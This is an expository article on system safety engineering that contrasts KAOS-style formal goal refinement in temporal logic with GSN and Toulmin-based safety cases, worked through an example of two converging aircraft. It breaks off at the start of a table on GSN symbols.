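# Formal Goal Refinement and Argument-Based Assurance for the Safety of Complex Systems

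## Two ways to show that a complex system is safe

System safety is the branch of engineering that tries to keep railways, aircraft, power stations and similar systems from harming people, property or the environment. Before such a system enters service, its developers usually have to convince a regulator or customer that it is safe enough to use. Engineers have two established ways of doing this. In formal goal refinement, they write a safety goal in a mathematical logic, split it into smaller goals, and prove that the smaller goals, together with stated facts about the world, guarantee the original goal. In argument-based assurance, they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on many kinds of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Reviewers then decide whether the argument is convincing.

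The two approaches share most of their vocabulary, but a few of the shared terms have different meanings in each.

### Accidents, hazards and risk

An accident, or loss, is an event that costs people something they value, such as a life, a vehicle or a clean river. A hazard comes before the loss. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to one method of hazard analysis, define it as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. In their example, a nuclear plant releases radioactive material. Whether the release kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how near the plant is to a city. The plant's engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over the city, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to enter. Flight is not a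 hazard, even though an aircraft in flight might crash, because an aircraft has to fly to do its job.

The example used throughout is two aircraft on converging courses that must keep a minimum separation. The accident is a collision. The hazard is the loss of minimum separation, which by itself hurts nobody, since the aircraft may still miss each other. Leveson and Thomas use this same hazard and invert it to get a safety requirement that aircraft must keep the minimum separation. They call this a system-level constraint. If aircraft do come too close, a further requirement is that someone or something must detect this and act to prevent a collision. Neither requirement specifies radar or an on-board warning device, because choosing a solution this early can hide better ones.

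A system can be hazardous even when all its parts work. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019), a survey of recurring designs and arguments, describes a mobile robot that kills someone while all its components work, because it has no function for stopping early when an obstacle moves. Similarly, two sound aircraft with alert crews can lose separation if a controller clears both to the same altitude.

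Risk combines how likely an undesired event is with how bad its consequences would be. *Definitions and Terminology*, a textbook chapter, traces this idea to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre and defines risk as the expected value of harm. Engineers often estimate likelihood and severity separately and then rank the pairs on a matrix. Gleirscher and Kugele report that regulators in Britain and Australia count a system as safe once every relevant risk is tolerable, meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth.

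### Goals, requirements and assumptions

A goal is a statement of what a system and its surroundings should together achieve, maintain or avoid. Axel van Lamsweerde, who helped develop the requirements method KAOS, points out in his survey *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001) that a goal may need several agents to cooperate. An agent is any active component with some choice of behaviour, whether a person, a device or a program. For example, keeping two aircraft apart takes controllers, crews, radar and radio.

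Engineers keep splitting a goal until each piece is something a single agent can take responsibility for. Van Lamsweerde calls the piece a requirement if that agent is part of the software under development, and an assumption if the agent belongs to the software's environment, since the software cannot enforce what happens there. For a team writing an alerting program for controllers, "crews begin the turn within thirty seconds of the instruction" is an assumption, and the team relies on training and regulation to make it true. A domain property is a statement about the physical or organisational world that engineers take as given in a proof, such as an upper limit on how fast two airliners can close on each other.

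In safety cases, the word "assumption" has another meaning. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC)'s *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which covers a graphical notation known as GSN, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. One of its examples is that all credible hazards have been identified. This statement concerns the analysts' own earlier work, and no component of the system could make it true. Evidence in a safety case is anything an author can cite in direct support of a claim, such as a test report or a fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of failures that would produce a hazard.

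### A logic for behaviour over time

Safety goals concern statements that can be true at one time and false at another, such as "The two aircraft are ten miles apart." Temporal logic is the branch of logic that deals with such statements.

A common version of it represents one possible course of events as a sequence of states, called a trace. Each state gives the value of every quantity of interest, such as the two positions, the two altitudes and the last instruction that the controller sent. A system has many possible traces because winds, crews and timings vary. A formula is true of the system when it is true of every trace the system can produce. Formulas mostly use four operators.

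| Operator | When it is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always P (□P) | P holds now and in every later state | The aircraft are always at least the minimum distance apart. |
| Eventually P (◇P) | P holds now or in some later state | The two courses eventually stop converging. |
| Next P (○P) | P holds in the state straight after this one | In the next state, the controller's screen shows the alert. |
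| P until Q (P U Q) | Q holds now or later, and P holds in every state before that | The first aircraft holds its altitude until the second has passed. |

Engineers can combine the operators. For example, □(alert → ◇turn) means that whenever the alert shows, one aircraft turns at that moment or later. This is nearly useless as a safety requirement because ◇ sets no deadline, so a turn an hour later would satisfy it. KAOS therefore uses a real-time version of the logic, in which the operators can include time limits.

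Suppose the minimum is five nautical miles and the aircraft are 9, 7, 5, 6 and 8 miles apart in successive states. This part of the trace does not violate the formula "always at least five". If the distances are instead 9, 7 and 4, the third state violates the formula, and no later state can make the trace satisfy it.

### The two meanings of "safety"

Logicians call statements that fail in this way "safety properties". According to Gleirscher and Kugele, Leslie Lamport distinguished them from liveness properties in 1977. A safety property states that something bad will never happen, and a liveness property states that something good will eventually happen. Ten years later, Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider showed that every property of behaviour can be split into a safety part and a liveness part.

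The bad thing in a safety property need not hurt anyone. "The printer never mixes two documents" is a safety property, and so is "nobody reads this file without permission", which most people would call a security requirement. A system can also satisfy a safety property and still endanger people. Two aircraft that keep circling ten miles apart never violate the minimum distance, but both eventually run out of fuel. Protecting the people on board also requires a liveness property stating that each aircraft eventually lands, preferably within a time limit.

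Freedom from harm, as regulators understand it, allows for a small remaining risk, whereas a safety property of a system is simply true or false. Gleirscher and Kugele relate the two by starting with a reliability requirement that the mean number of steps before the first bad thing must exceed some number n. Replacing "mean" with "minimum" and letting n grow to infinity turns this requirement into a safety property. A safety property is therefore a much stronger demand than a reliability target, and an engineer who proves one has ruled out the bad thing on every trace of the model. But the proof covers only that one bad thing, and whether ruling it out makes anybody safer depends on the hazard analysis that picked it and on how well the model matches the aircraft.

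### Systems of systems and emergent behaviour

Leveson and Thomas define a system as a set of components that act together towards a common goal, and they advise analysts to draw its boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. That advice is hard to follow for a system of systems, a set of independently run systems that work together for a shared purpose, because nobody designs the whole. In air traffic, for example, the two converging aircraft may belong to different airlines and be in contact with different control centres, and each of these organisations changes its equipment and procedures on its own schedule.

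A working definition of emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole that arises from interaction and that the terms used for the parts do not describe, though researchers disagree over how to make this precise. For example, two aircraft crews might each follow the sensible rule "turn away from the other aircraft" while seeing the other's position a few seconds late. Both turn, find that the turn has not helped, and turn back, so the two flight paths begin to weave. Neither crew's rule includes weaving. Safety may be emergent in a related sense. Gleirscher and Kugele endorse a view they attribute to Nancy Leveson, that safety emerges from properties of elements of both the system and its environment. They add that engineers can restate safety as a composite of properties of the parts once they have divided the system into parts. Formal refinement depends on engineers being able to do this in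 practice. Much of the case for using arguments in place of proofs rests on doubt that they can, at least where many independent parts interact.

### One shape of tree, two kinds of link

Engineers in both traditions draw a tree, with the main safety goal at the top and smaller goals beneath it. For the two aircraft, the boxes in the two diagrams might hold almost the same words. The top goal would be that the aircraft always keep the minimum distance, and the goals below it would be that the controller's screen shows both positions accurately, the controller tells one aircraft to turn in good time, and the crew comply. But the lines between the boxes mean different things in the two diagrams.

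In a formal refinement, engineers prove that each parent goal holds on every trace where its subgoals and the domain properties hold. For the aircraft example, they have to put figures on "accurately" and "in good time", and state how tightly an airliner can turn and how fast the two aircraft can close on each other. If they leave out the closing speed, the proof fails, as it should, because on some traces the aircraft approach so fast that even a prompt turn comes too late. Once the proof succeeds, anyone who doubts the conclusion has to dispute a premise or the translation from English into logic.

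GSN's wording is surprisingly close to this. In SCSC's definition, a line from a goal to its subgoals asserts that the truth of the subgoals is sufficient to establish the goal. This is the argument's author's assertion, and readers must judge whether it holds. SCSC adds that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true, and that its purpose is to let readers understand the basis of a claim and challenge it. So a reviewer may accept all three subgoals about the aircraft and still reject the step to the top goal. For example, the reviewer may ask what happens if avoiding a third aircraft forces the crew to turn back. The author then adds another subgoal or explains why the case does not matter, and the reviewer may raise another question.

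The trees also end in different places. A formal refinement stops at goals that single agents still have to meet. A safety case continues down to evidence, such as radar trials or records of controllers' training, because its readers want to know about the system as built and operated.

This contrast describes the two approaches in their pure forms. The formal layer of KAOS is optional, and van Lamsweerde writes that engineers typically use it only for the critical aspects of a system. Where they leave it out, a line in a KAOS tree also records somebody's judgement.

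The diagrams look alike for historical reasons. Safety cases as an explicit practice go back to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, but researchers laid their conceptual basis only in the 1990s, according to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins. They drew largely on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who had studied how people support claims in everyday reasoning, outside formal logic. *Goal-directed concept acquisition in requirements elicitation*, by Dardenne, Fickas and van Lamsweerde (1991), was early work on what became KAOS. It presented a way to build a specification by working backwards from goals, with a simple lift as the example.

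A group at the University of York first tried to apply Toulmin's scheme directly to industrial safety cases. The scheme did not suit the users, who needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail. According to the university's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, the group therefore combined Toulmin's ideas with goal hierarchies like those in KAOS to create GSN. Habli and colleagues trace Claim Argument Evidence, another graphical notation for safety arguments, to the same two sources.

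GSN was closer to formal goal refinement in its first years than it is now. In *Safety Case Development* (1995), Wilson, Kelly and McDermid defined a goal as a requirement, target or constraint that the system has to meet. They wrote that solving the subgoals "entails" solving the original goal, using a term from formal logic. In the current standard, a goal is a claim, which may turn out to be false. For example, "the aircraft shall stay apart" has become "the aircraft stay apart".

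## Proving that subgoals guarantee a safety goal

KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied", uses "goal" in the older sense of something that a system has to meet. Axel van Lamsweerde, Robert Darimont, Emmanuel Letier and their colleagues developed the method, and their case for proof begins with the causes of dangerous faults. Van Lamsweerde's *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* cites Robyn Lutz's study of software errors in NASA's Voyager and Galileo programmes. Lutz found that safety-related faults came mainly from mistakes in the requirements, meaning what engineers had decided the software should do.

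KAOS gives engineers a test for missing requirements, which van Lamsweerde calls a satisfaction argument:

R, E, D ⊢ G

Here R stands for the requirements on the software, E for the assumptions about the people and devices around it (also called expectations), D for the domain properties and G for the goal. The symbol ⊢ means that G can be proved from the statements on its left. A set of requirements is complete when such a proof exists for every goal the engineers have identified. If they have forgotten a requirement that a goal depends on, that goal cannot be proved.

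A proof covers every trace of the model, including those that testers and reviewers would not think to examine. It also produces a list of everything the conclusion depends on. Each item is either a statement about the world that an expert can check or a duty that one person, device or program has to carry out.

### Writing goals as formulas

The notation P ⇒ Q abbreviates □(P → Q), which means that Q holds in every state where P holds. P W N, read "P unless N", means that P holds until N does, or forever if N never does. A time limit follows the operator, so ◇≤6s P means that P holds at some point in the next six seconds, and □≤6s P means that P holds throughout the next six seconds.

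Most goals in KAOS fit one of a few patterns, in which C is the current condition, T is the target and N is a condition that ends the obligation.

| Type of goal | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | C ⇒ ◇T | After someone reports an incident, an ambulance reaches the scene within 14 minutes. |
| Maintain | C ⇒ T, or C ⇒ T W N | While a train is moving, its doors are closed. |
| Avoid | C ⇒ ¬T, or C ⇒ ¬T W N | While a reactor is starting up normally, the emergency coolant signal is not on. |

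Engineers can write simple temporal logic without having studied it, because they only have to pick the keyword and fill in the conditions. Some aims do not fit this form. In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, van Lamsweerde distinguishes "soft goals", which a system can satisfy to varying degrees, with no clear line between success and failure. Engineers use soft goals to choose between designs, but the proofs cover only goals that each trace either satisfies or violates.

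### The conditions on a refinement

Suppose engineers replace a goal G by subgoals G1 to Gn. Given the domain properties Dom, van Lamsweerde counts the refinement as correct when it meets three conditions:

- Completeness: {G1, …, Gn, Dom} ⊨ G. On every trace where the subgoals and the domain properties hold, the goal holds too.
- Minimality: if the engineers drop any one subgoal, the rest no longer entail G.
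- Consistency: {G1, …, Gn, Dom} ⊭ false. The subgoals and domain properties can all hold together on at least one trace.

Completeness matters most for safety. Minimality excludes requirements that cost money and contribute nothing to the goal. Consistency is needed because contradictory subgoals hold on no trace, so they logically entail everything, including the goal.

The consistency condition is weaker than it sounds, because it requires only one trace on which all the goals hold. In *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (2003), van Lamsweerde and Letier use the example of a nuclear power plant's safety injection system, which responds to a loss of coolant. One goal requires the injection signal to be on exactly when the water pressure is low, and another requires it to be off during normal start-up and cool-down. Both goals can hold on a trace where the pressure is never low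 during those phases, so they are logically consistent. But if the pressure is low during normal start-up, no design can satisfy both. Van Lamsweerde and Letier look for such situations separately, using patterns for conflicts between goals. They resolve this conflict by weakening the first goal, so that low pressure turns the signal on except during normal start-up and cool-down.

### Why engineers can reuse a proof

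An engineer could prove each refinement from scratch with a theorem prover for temporal logic. Van Lamsweerde calls this a heavyweight approach, since it requires an expert user and a failed attempt gives little indication of what is wrong. The usual alternative is a catalogue of ready-made refinements, which goes back to *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (Darimont and van Lamsweerde, 1996). Three common patterns each refine the goal C ⇒ ◇T.

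| Pattern | Subgoals and domain properties |
|---|---|
| Milestone | C ⇒ ◇M, and M ⇒ ◇T |
| Case split | C ∧ Case1 ⇒ ◇T1, C ∧ Case2 ⇒ ◇T2, and T1 ∨ T2 ⇒ ◇T, where exactly one of the two cases holds |
| Guard introduction | C ⇒ ◇D, C ∧ D ⇒ ◇T, and C ⇒ C W T |

Van Lamsweerde uses a milestone to refine the ambulance goal: the dispatching system first allocates an ambulance, and the allocated ambulance then reaches the scene. Further down, a case split separates ambulances that are already on the road from those waiting at a station. (The diagram of the case split in his paper has T1 ∧ T2 where the table has T1 ∨ T2. This must be a slip. In either case only one of the two targets has to come true, so a system could meet all the subgoals as printed without ever reaching T.)

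The guard pattern is the least obvious of the three patterns. Let C mean that a train is on a certain block of track, D that the signal ahead is set to "go", and T that the train is on the next block. The pattern needs three subgoals. The first two are that the signal eventually changes to "go" and that a train with a "go" signal eventually moves on. The third, which an engineer might omit, is C ⇒ C W T, which requires the train to stay on its block until it reaches the next one. Without this subgoal, the train might leave its block in some other way before the signal changes.

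With this subgoal added, the proof is short. Suppose that C holds now and T never does. Then C holds forever, because only T could end it. At some point D becomes true as well. Once C and D both hold, T must eventually hold, which contradicts the supposition. Van Lamsweerde writes this proof out in eleven formal steps.

The letters in those steps are placeholders, so the proof remains valid when engineers replace the conditions about trains with ones about ambulances or aircraft. Van Lamsweerde's claim that they don't have to prove the new refinement themselves is true of completeness, but the replacement can destroy minimality or consistency. If M and C are the same condition, for example, the subgoal C ⇒ ◇M is trivially true and therefore redundant.

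Patterns also help engineers find gaps. When the two subgoals about the train match part of the guard pattern, the remaining part is the missing subgoal. A tool called FAUST can find the same gap by searching for a trace of limited length on which the subgoals and domain properties hold but the goal fails. For the train, it produced a trace on which the train goes back to the previous block. Such a trace shows that the refinement is wrong, but because the search has a length limit, finding none does not prove that a refinement is right.

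### When one agent can meet a goal

Refinement stops when each remaining goal can be assigned to a single agent. In *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, Letier and van Lamsweerde define when this is possible. Each agent monitors some variables and controls others, and at most one agent controls each variable. At every step, an agent chooses the next values of the variables it controls based on what it has observed so far. A goal is realizable by an agent if some rule for making these choices produces exactly the behaviours the goal allows.

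Letier and van Lamsweerde require an agent to realize a goal exactly, without ruling out behaviour that the goal permits. In one of their examples, the controller of a mine pump can set the pump switch but cannot monitor the water level. It could still satisfy "the switch is on whenever the water is high" by leaving the switch on forever. This does not count as realizing the goal, because the goal also allows the switch to be off when the water is not high.

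They prove that a goal is unrealizable by an agent if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The goal depends on a variable that the agent can neither monitor nor control.
- The goal constrains a variable that the agent cannot control.
- The goal depends on the future. An example is the goal that a level-crossing gate is open whenever no train will be in the crossing during the next few minutes.
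- Events outside the agent's control can make the goal impossible, as when no ambulance near an incident is free.
- The goal has no deadline, so the agent could put it off forever without violating it at any particular moment.

The ban on depending on the future also rules out instant reactions. An agent that observes something in one state can act on it only in the next state, which is why many software goals contain the operator ○.

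Each of these problems has tactics that split the goal into parts that agents can handle, and safety cases have since used KAOS tactics in GSN diagrams. One example concerns reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing. The goal is MovingOnRunway ⇒ ○ReverseThrustEnabled, but the autopilot cannot monitor whether the aircraft is moving on the runway. Letier and van Lamsweerde therefore assume that the aircraft is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels are turning, and they make a sensor responsible for sending pulses exactly when the wheels turn. This leaves the autopilot with a goal it can realize, WheelsPulseOn ⇒ ○ReverseThrustEnabled. They remark that the wheel assumption is too strong, because an aircraft can aquaplane on a wet runway.

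For each requirement on the new software, engineers also have to specify the operations that the software performs. Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals*, separate what an operation does from the rules on when the software may or must perform it. The software may perform an operation only when its required precondition holds. When a trigger condition holds, the software must perform the operation at once, if the operation applies in the current state. Together, the rules have to entail the requirement, so this step also needs a proof, and again there is a catalogue of patterns.

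### Two aircraft on converging courses

Suppose the two converging aircraft must stay at least 1,000 m apart, the system declares a conflict at 10,000 m, and the aircraft can approach each other at no more than 250 m/s. These are round numbers, not real aviation standards. The aircraft would take at least 9,000 ÷ 250 = 36 seconds to close the 9,000 m between the two distances. The engineers divide this time into 6 seconds to detect the conflict, 10 to respond and 20 for the manoeuvre to take effect.

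Let d be the distance in metres and d′ the distance in the next state, one second later. The goal is a Maintain goal, □(d ≥ 1,000). "Diverted" means one aircraft is turning onto or flying a new course the controller has given it. "Clear" means the courses do not converge.

| Subgoal | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | d = 10,000 ⇒ ◇≤6s Alert | The controller sees an alert within 6 seconds of the conflict. |
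| Respond | Alert ⇒ ◇≤10s Diverted | One aircraft begins to turn within 10 seconds of the alert. |
| Take effect | Diverted ⇒ ◇≤20s Clear | Within another 20 seconds, the courses no longer converge. |
| Hold | Clear ⇒ Clear W (d > 10,000) | The courses stay clear until the aircraft are more than 10,000 m apart. |

The proof uses four domain properties.

| Domain property | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
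| Start | d > 10,000 in the first state | The aircraft are far apart to begin with. |
| Speed | □(d′ ≥ d − 250) | The distance falls by at most 250 m each second. |
| Entry | d > 10,000 ⇒ (d > 10,000) W (d = 10,000) | The aircraft cannot come closer than 10,000 m without a state in which they are exactly 10,000 m apart. |
| Geometry | Clear ⇒ d′ ≥ d | While the courses do not converge, the distance does not fall. |

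Suppose that the aircraft come closer than 1,000 m, and consider the first state in which this happens. Start implies that they were once more than 10,000 m apart, and Entry implies that they were exactly 10,000 m apart when they last came inside that distance. We measure time from that moment.

Detect guarantees that the controller has an alert by the time the clock shows 6 seconds. Respond then guarantees that one aircraft is diverted by the time it shows 16 seconds, and Take effect guarantees that the courses are clear by 36 seconds. This part of the argument uses the milestone pattern twice and adds up the deadlines. By Speed, the distance falls by at most 36 × 250 = 9,000 m in that time, so it is still at least 1,000 m when the courses become clear.

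The violation must come later. But by Hold, the courses stay clear until the aircraft are more than 10,000 m apart, which does not happen before the violation. By Geometry, the distance does not fall in the meantime. So the aircraft are still at least 1,000 m apart at the supposed violation, which is a contradiction. The subgoals and domain properties therefore entail the goal.

The refinement is also minimal, because if the engineers drop Detect, Respond or Take effect, there is a trace on which the aircraft keep flying towards each other. It is consistent, because all the statements are true on a trace where one aircraft turns in time and the two pass safely.

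Hold takes none of the 36 seconds, so an engineer who only divided the time could easily forget it. Without Hold, the crews could turn away, reach 1,000 m with their courses clear, and then turn back towards each other. The train that left its block too early exposed the same kind of gap.

With one state per second, the clock could start up to 250 m late without Entry. For example, the aircraft could be 10,100 m apart in one state and 9,850 m apart in the next. The clock would then start 150 m late, and because the engineers have allocated all 36 seconds, the aircraft could end up 850 m apart. Engineers who do not want to rely on Entry could declare the conflict at the first state where the distance is 10,250 m or less.

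The next task is to find agents for the subgoals. The alerting program cannot monitor the true distance, only the radar reading r, so Detect needs a milestone:

- The radar reading falls to 10,000 m or less within 5 seconds of the true distance reaching it: d = 10,000 ⇒ ◇≤5s (r ≤ 10,000). This is an expectation of the radar.
- The program shows an alert in the next state: r ≤ 10,000 ⇒ ○Alert. This is a requirement on the software.

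Respond splits in the same way into two expectations, that the controller gives an instruction within 4 seconds of the alert and that the crew begin to turn within 6 seconds of the instruction. Allowing crews 30 seconds to turn, as in the previous section's example, would have used up nearly all the available time.

Take effect depends on how aircraft turn. This adds the domain property that if an aircraft keeps to its new course for 20 seconds, the courses are clear by the end of that time. The crew then have to keep to the new course until the courses are clear. They cannot monitor when that happens, so the engineers would have to refine the goal again, for example by making the controller responsible for telling the crew when they may leave the course. Hold needs similar refinement because it involves both crews.

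The requirement on the alerting program leads to two operations. One shows the alert and has r ≤ 10,000 as its trigger condition. The other removes the alert and has r > 10,000 as its required precondition. Without that precondition, the program could show an alert and then remove it while the aircraft were still in conflict.

This proof is small enough to check by hand. For larger models, researchers have translated KAOS goals into Event-B, a formal method with tools that generate the proof obligations and help engineers prove them. In one version, engineers start with a single model of the whole system and refine it into a separate model for each agent, according to the information the agent can control. Event-B has no built-in clock, so engineers have to represent deadlines, such as the 6 seconds for detection, with explicit variables.

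### What if the goals are too ideal?

In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier acknowledge that the goals and assumptions engineers first write down tend to be too ideal, and that people, devices and software will sometimes violate them, as when a crew mishears an instruction or a radar fails. Engineers may learn little about the real system from a proof that rests on such premises, even if the proof is valid. Van Lamsweerde and Letier therefore look systematically for the ways each goal could fail, while the design is still cheap to change.

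They define an obstacle O to a goal G by two conditions:

- {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G. If the obstacle occurs, the goal fails.
- {O, Dom} ⊭ false. The obstacle is possible, given what the engineers know about the domain.

Engineers can derive obstacles to the assumption about the aircraft wheels, MovingOnRunway ⇒ WheelsTurning, by starting from its negation. The negation is ◇(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsTurning), which means that at some time the aircraft is moving on the runway and its wheels are not turning. The engineers then ask what has to be true for the wheels to turn. One domain property is WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬Aquaplaning, which is equivalent to Aquaplaning ⇒ ¬WheelsTurning. Replacing ¬WheelsTurning in the negation with Aquaplaning gives the obstacle ◇(MovingOnRunway ∧ Aquaplaning). Van Lamsweerde and Letier call this step regression. The wheels must also be out and unblocked, so the same step yields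 two more obstacles. Engineers can repeat the step on each result until they reach causes specific enough to deal with.

The method also applies to people. The expectation placed on the crew is Instructed ⇒ ◇≤6s Diverted, and its negation is ◇(Instructed ∧ □≤6s ¬Diverted). A crew can follow an instruction only if they have heard it, so one obstacle is that they do not hear it within six seconds of its being given. Further regression might identify a blocked radio frequency as the reason.

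A set of obstacles to a goal is complete if the goal must hold whenever none of them occurs. Van Lamsweerde and Letier stress that completeness depends on what the engineers know about the domain. The three obstacles to the wheels assumption form a complete set only if it is a domain property that wheels which are out and unblocked always turn when an aircraft moves along the runway without aquaplaning.

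The definition of an obstacle also limits what regression can find. Two aircraft approaching each other at 300 m/s would cover 10,800 m in the 36 seconds, more than the distance between them when the clock starts. This is not an obstacle under the definition, because it contradicts the domain property Speed. Regression can reveal that engineers have trusted a crew or a sensor too much, but not that a domain property is false, so somebody has to question the domain properties by other means.

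Computers can do part of the search. Van Lamsweerde describes a procedure in which a model checker first looks for a trace that satisfies the domain properties but violates the goal, and another that satisfies both. A learning program then looks for a general condition that covers the first trace and excludes the second. In his example, the goal is that the system mobilises an allocated ambulance by phone in the next state. The model checker found a trace in which the crew ignore the call, and the learning program proposed the obstacle "an ambulance is allocated and its crew are not responsive". The engineers add the negation of this obstacle to the background facts and repeat the procedure until the set of obstacles is complete. They still choose among the proposed conditions and may have to supply new domain properties.

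### Dealing with obstacles

Once engineers have found an obstacle, they can choose among several kinds of response. For a crew who do not hear the controller's instruction, they could:

- give the job to another agent, for example by having a device on board tell the crew to turn;
- prevent the obstacle, for example by reserving a radio frequency for urgent instructions;
- make the obstacle rarer through training or incentives;
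- restore the goal after it fails, by having the controller repeat the instruction;
- keep the failure from spreading, by adding a backup that protects the higher-level goal even when the instruction does not get through.

They could also change the domain. If a new speed rule limited the closing speed to 200 m/s, the aircraft would have 45 seconds instead of 36, and the controller would have time to repeat the instruction. Alternatively, they could weaken the goal so that it no longer covers the awkward case. According to van Lamsweerde, this is one of the most common responses. However, if the crew have to respond only to instructions that they hear, then either another subgoal must guarantee that they hear them, or the parent goal becomes weaker too. Weakening the parent goal may be unacceptable if it is a safety goal.

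Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried the method on the London ambulance service's computer dispatch system, which failed twice in October and November 1992. They reconstructed the system's goals from the official inquiry's report, derived obstacles to those goals, and compared the obstacles with what had gone wrong. The obstacles covered the problems that had occurred during the failures and many others that could have occurred but did not. This shows that the method can express realistic failures in detail. It is weaker evidence that the method would have predicted them, because the analysts worked from a report that described them.

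### Goals that hold most of the time

Some obstacles will remain, and some standards allow for this. ORCON, a standard for ambulance services, requires ambulances to reach an incident within 14 minutes in at least 95% of cases. Van Lamsweerde therefore describes a version of KAOS in which each goal has a required probability and an estimated one. The estimate counts only the cases in which the goal applies, so a case in which nobody reports an incident does not count as a success for the ambulance service.

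Engineers first estimate the probabilities of the most specific obstacles, from statistics or expert judgement, and work upwards. In van Lamsweerde's example, an ambulance crew is in an unfamiliar area with probability 0.2, its satellite navigation fails with probability 0.1, and it gets lost in 95% of the cases where both happen. The probability of getting lost is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019. He combines this with the probabilities of a traffic jam (0.02) and a breakdown (0.005), and finds that a mobilised ambulance arrives late in about 4.3% of cases. When he adds the failures that can happen before the ambulance sets out, the estimate for the whole goal is 92.8%, 2.2 percentage points below the required 95%. None of the three obstacles to the journey would alone bring the estimate below 95%, but any two of them would. The worst pair is getting lost and traffic jams, so van Lamsweerde would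 deal with those first.

These calculations rely on the subgoals being independent. Van Lamsweerde argues that the subgoals of a complete, consistent and minimal refinement are independent, which lets him multiply their probabilities. However, logical independence does not guarantee statistical independence. His model has two ways to mobilise an ambulance at a station, by phone and by fax, which work with probabilities 0.95 and 0.90. If their failures are independent, at least one of them works 99.5% of the time. If the phone fails only in power cuts that also stop the fax, the figure is 95%. The error matters most for backups, where safety engineers most need accurate figures. Cailliau's doctoral thesis, *Software Requirements Engineering* (2018), which van Lamsweerde supervised, takes this risk-driven approach further.

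### What the proof establishes

The proof about the two aircraft shows that they are at least 1,000 m apart in every state of every trace where the four subgoals and the four domain properties hold. This covers every combination of weather, crew behaviour and timing that satisfies those premises, including a slow radar and a slow controller on the same day, provided each meets its deadline.

The proof assumes that its premises are true. People who know the airspace have to judge whether the closing speed is really limited to 250 m/s, and the engineers need trials and records to check whether crews turn within six seconds. A third aircraft that forced a crew to turn back would make Hold false. The engineers must also have translated the English into logic correctly, chosen the right hazard, and made no mistake in the proof. They need separate evidence that the alerting program's code performs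 its two operations as specified.

The conditional statement can also help explain a failure. If the proof is sound and two aircraft come within 1,000 m of each other, at least one of the eight premises was false on that occasion. Investigators can compare each premise with the radar, radio and flight records to find out which.

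## Arguing from evidence that a system is safe enough

One of the eight premises in the proof about the two aircraft is that crews begin to turn within six seconds. Logic alone cannot establish this, so somebody has to time real crews. Engineers then have to explain in a safety case why those crews were typical, how much a slower crew would matter, and what else could bring the aircraft too close.

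Much of the method comes from Tim Kelly and John McDermid at the University of York, and from Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at Adelard, a British safety consultancy. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) explains that a safety case claims only acceptable safety because absolute safety is unachievable, and only in a stated context because almost anything, even a house brick, is dangerous if misused.

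### Why engineers write arguments

The safety cases Kelly reviewed commonly contained hundreds of pages of fault trees and tables of possible failures, but little explanation of how these related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess the argument. He concluded that a safety case needs an argument that explains its evidence, as well as evidence that supports the argument.

An argument can also combine very different kinds of support. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) distinguishes three types of argument, all of which can appear in one safety case. A deterministic argument applies fixed rules to reach a true-or-false result, as in a formal proof that a program meets its specification. A probabilistic argument uses statistics, for example to estimate a radar's failure rate from tests. A qualitative argument appeals to rules that bear only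 indirectly on the claim, such as standards for staff training. A proof can use staff training only by taking some statement about the staff as a premise, and that statement still needs its own argument. On this view, argument is the more general method and can use proof as one kind of support.

Engineers can also give two independent arguments for the same claim, so that the claim still has support if one argument is flawed. A minimal formal refinement lacks this redundancy because the proof depends on every subgoal.

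Writing the argument early can improve the design. Kelly retells British Nuclear Fuels' experience with a plant at Sellafield. The designers completed a firm proposal before the safety department examined it, and the department found hazards that made a convincing safety case impossible. An expensive redesign, produced in the same way, had other serious problems. The company reached an acceptable design only at the third redesign, when it made the safety case part of the design requirements.

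A safety argument can be expensive to produce. Bishop and Bloomfield report that assessing the software of a reactor protection system at Darlington in Canada took about 50 person-years, probably more than developing it. They advise engineers to include the cost of the argument when comparing designs, and to prefer simple designs built from components with a known record.

### Toulmin's model of argument

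Both main notations for safety cases draw on Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). The book distinguishes six elements of an argument, whereas formal logic has only premises and conclusions.

| Element | Toulmin's example | An aircraft example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject. | This crew will begin to turn within 6 seconds of an instruction. |
| Data | He was born in Bermuda. | Similar crews did so in a simulator. |
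| Warrant, which links the data to the claim | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. | Crews generally respond in flight as they do in a simulator. |
| Backing, which supports the warrant | The nationality laws | Studies comparing response times in simulators and in flight |
| Qualifier | Presumably | Very probably |
| Rebuttal | Unless both his parents were foreign | Unless another transmission blocks the radio frequency |

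*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes most safety arguments as inductive, meaning that their evidence makes a claim probable without guaranteeing it. In Toulmin's example, Harry's birth in Bermuda makes it probable that he is a British subject, but a new fact about his parents could overturn that conclusion without changing where he was born. Hawkins also stresses that Toulmin's approach includes testing an argument to strengthen it.

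The backing people accept for a warrant also depends on the field. Physics and sensor tests can back a warrant about radar, but one about tired crews needs research on people.

### Two notations for safety arguments

In GSN, each element of an argument has its own symbol.

| Element | Symbol | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
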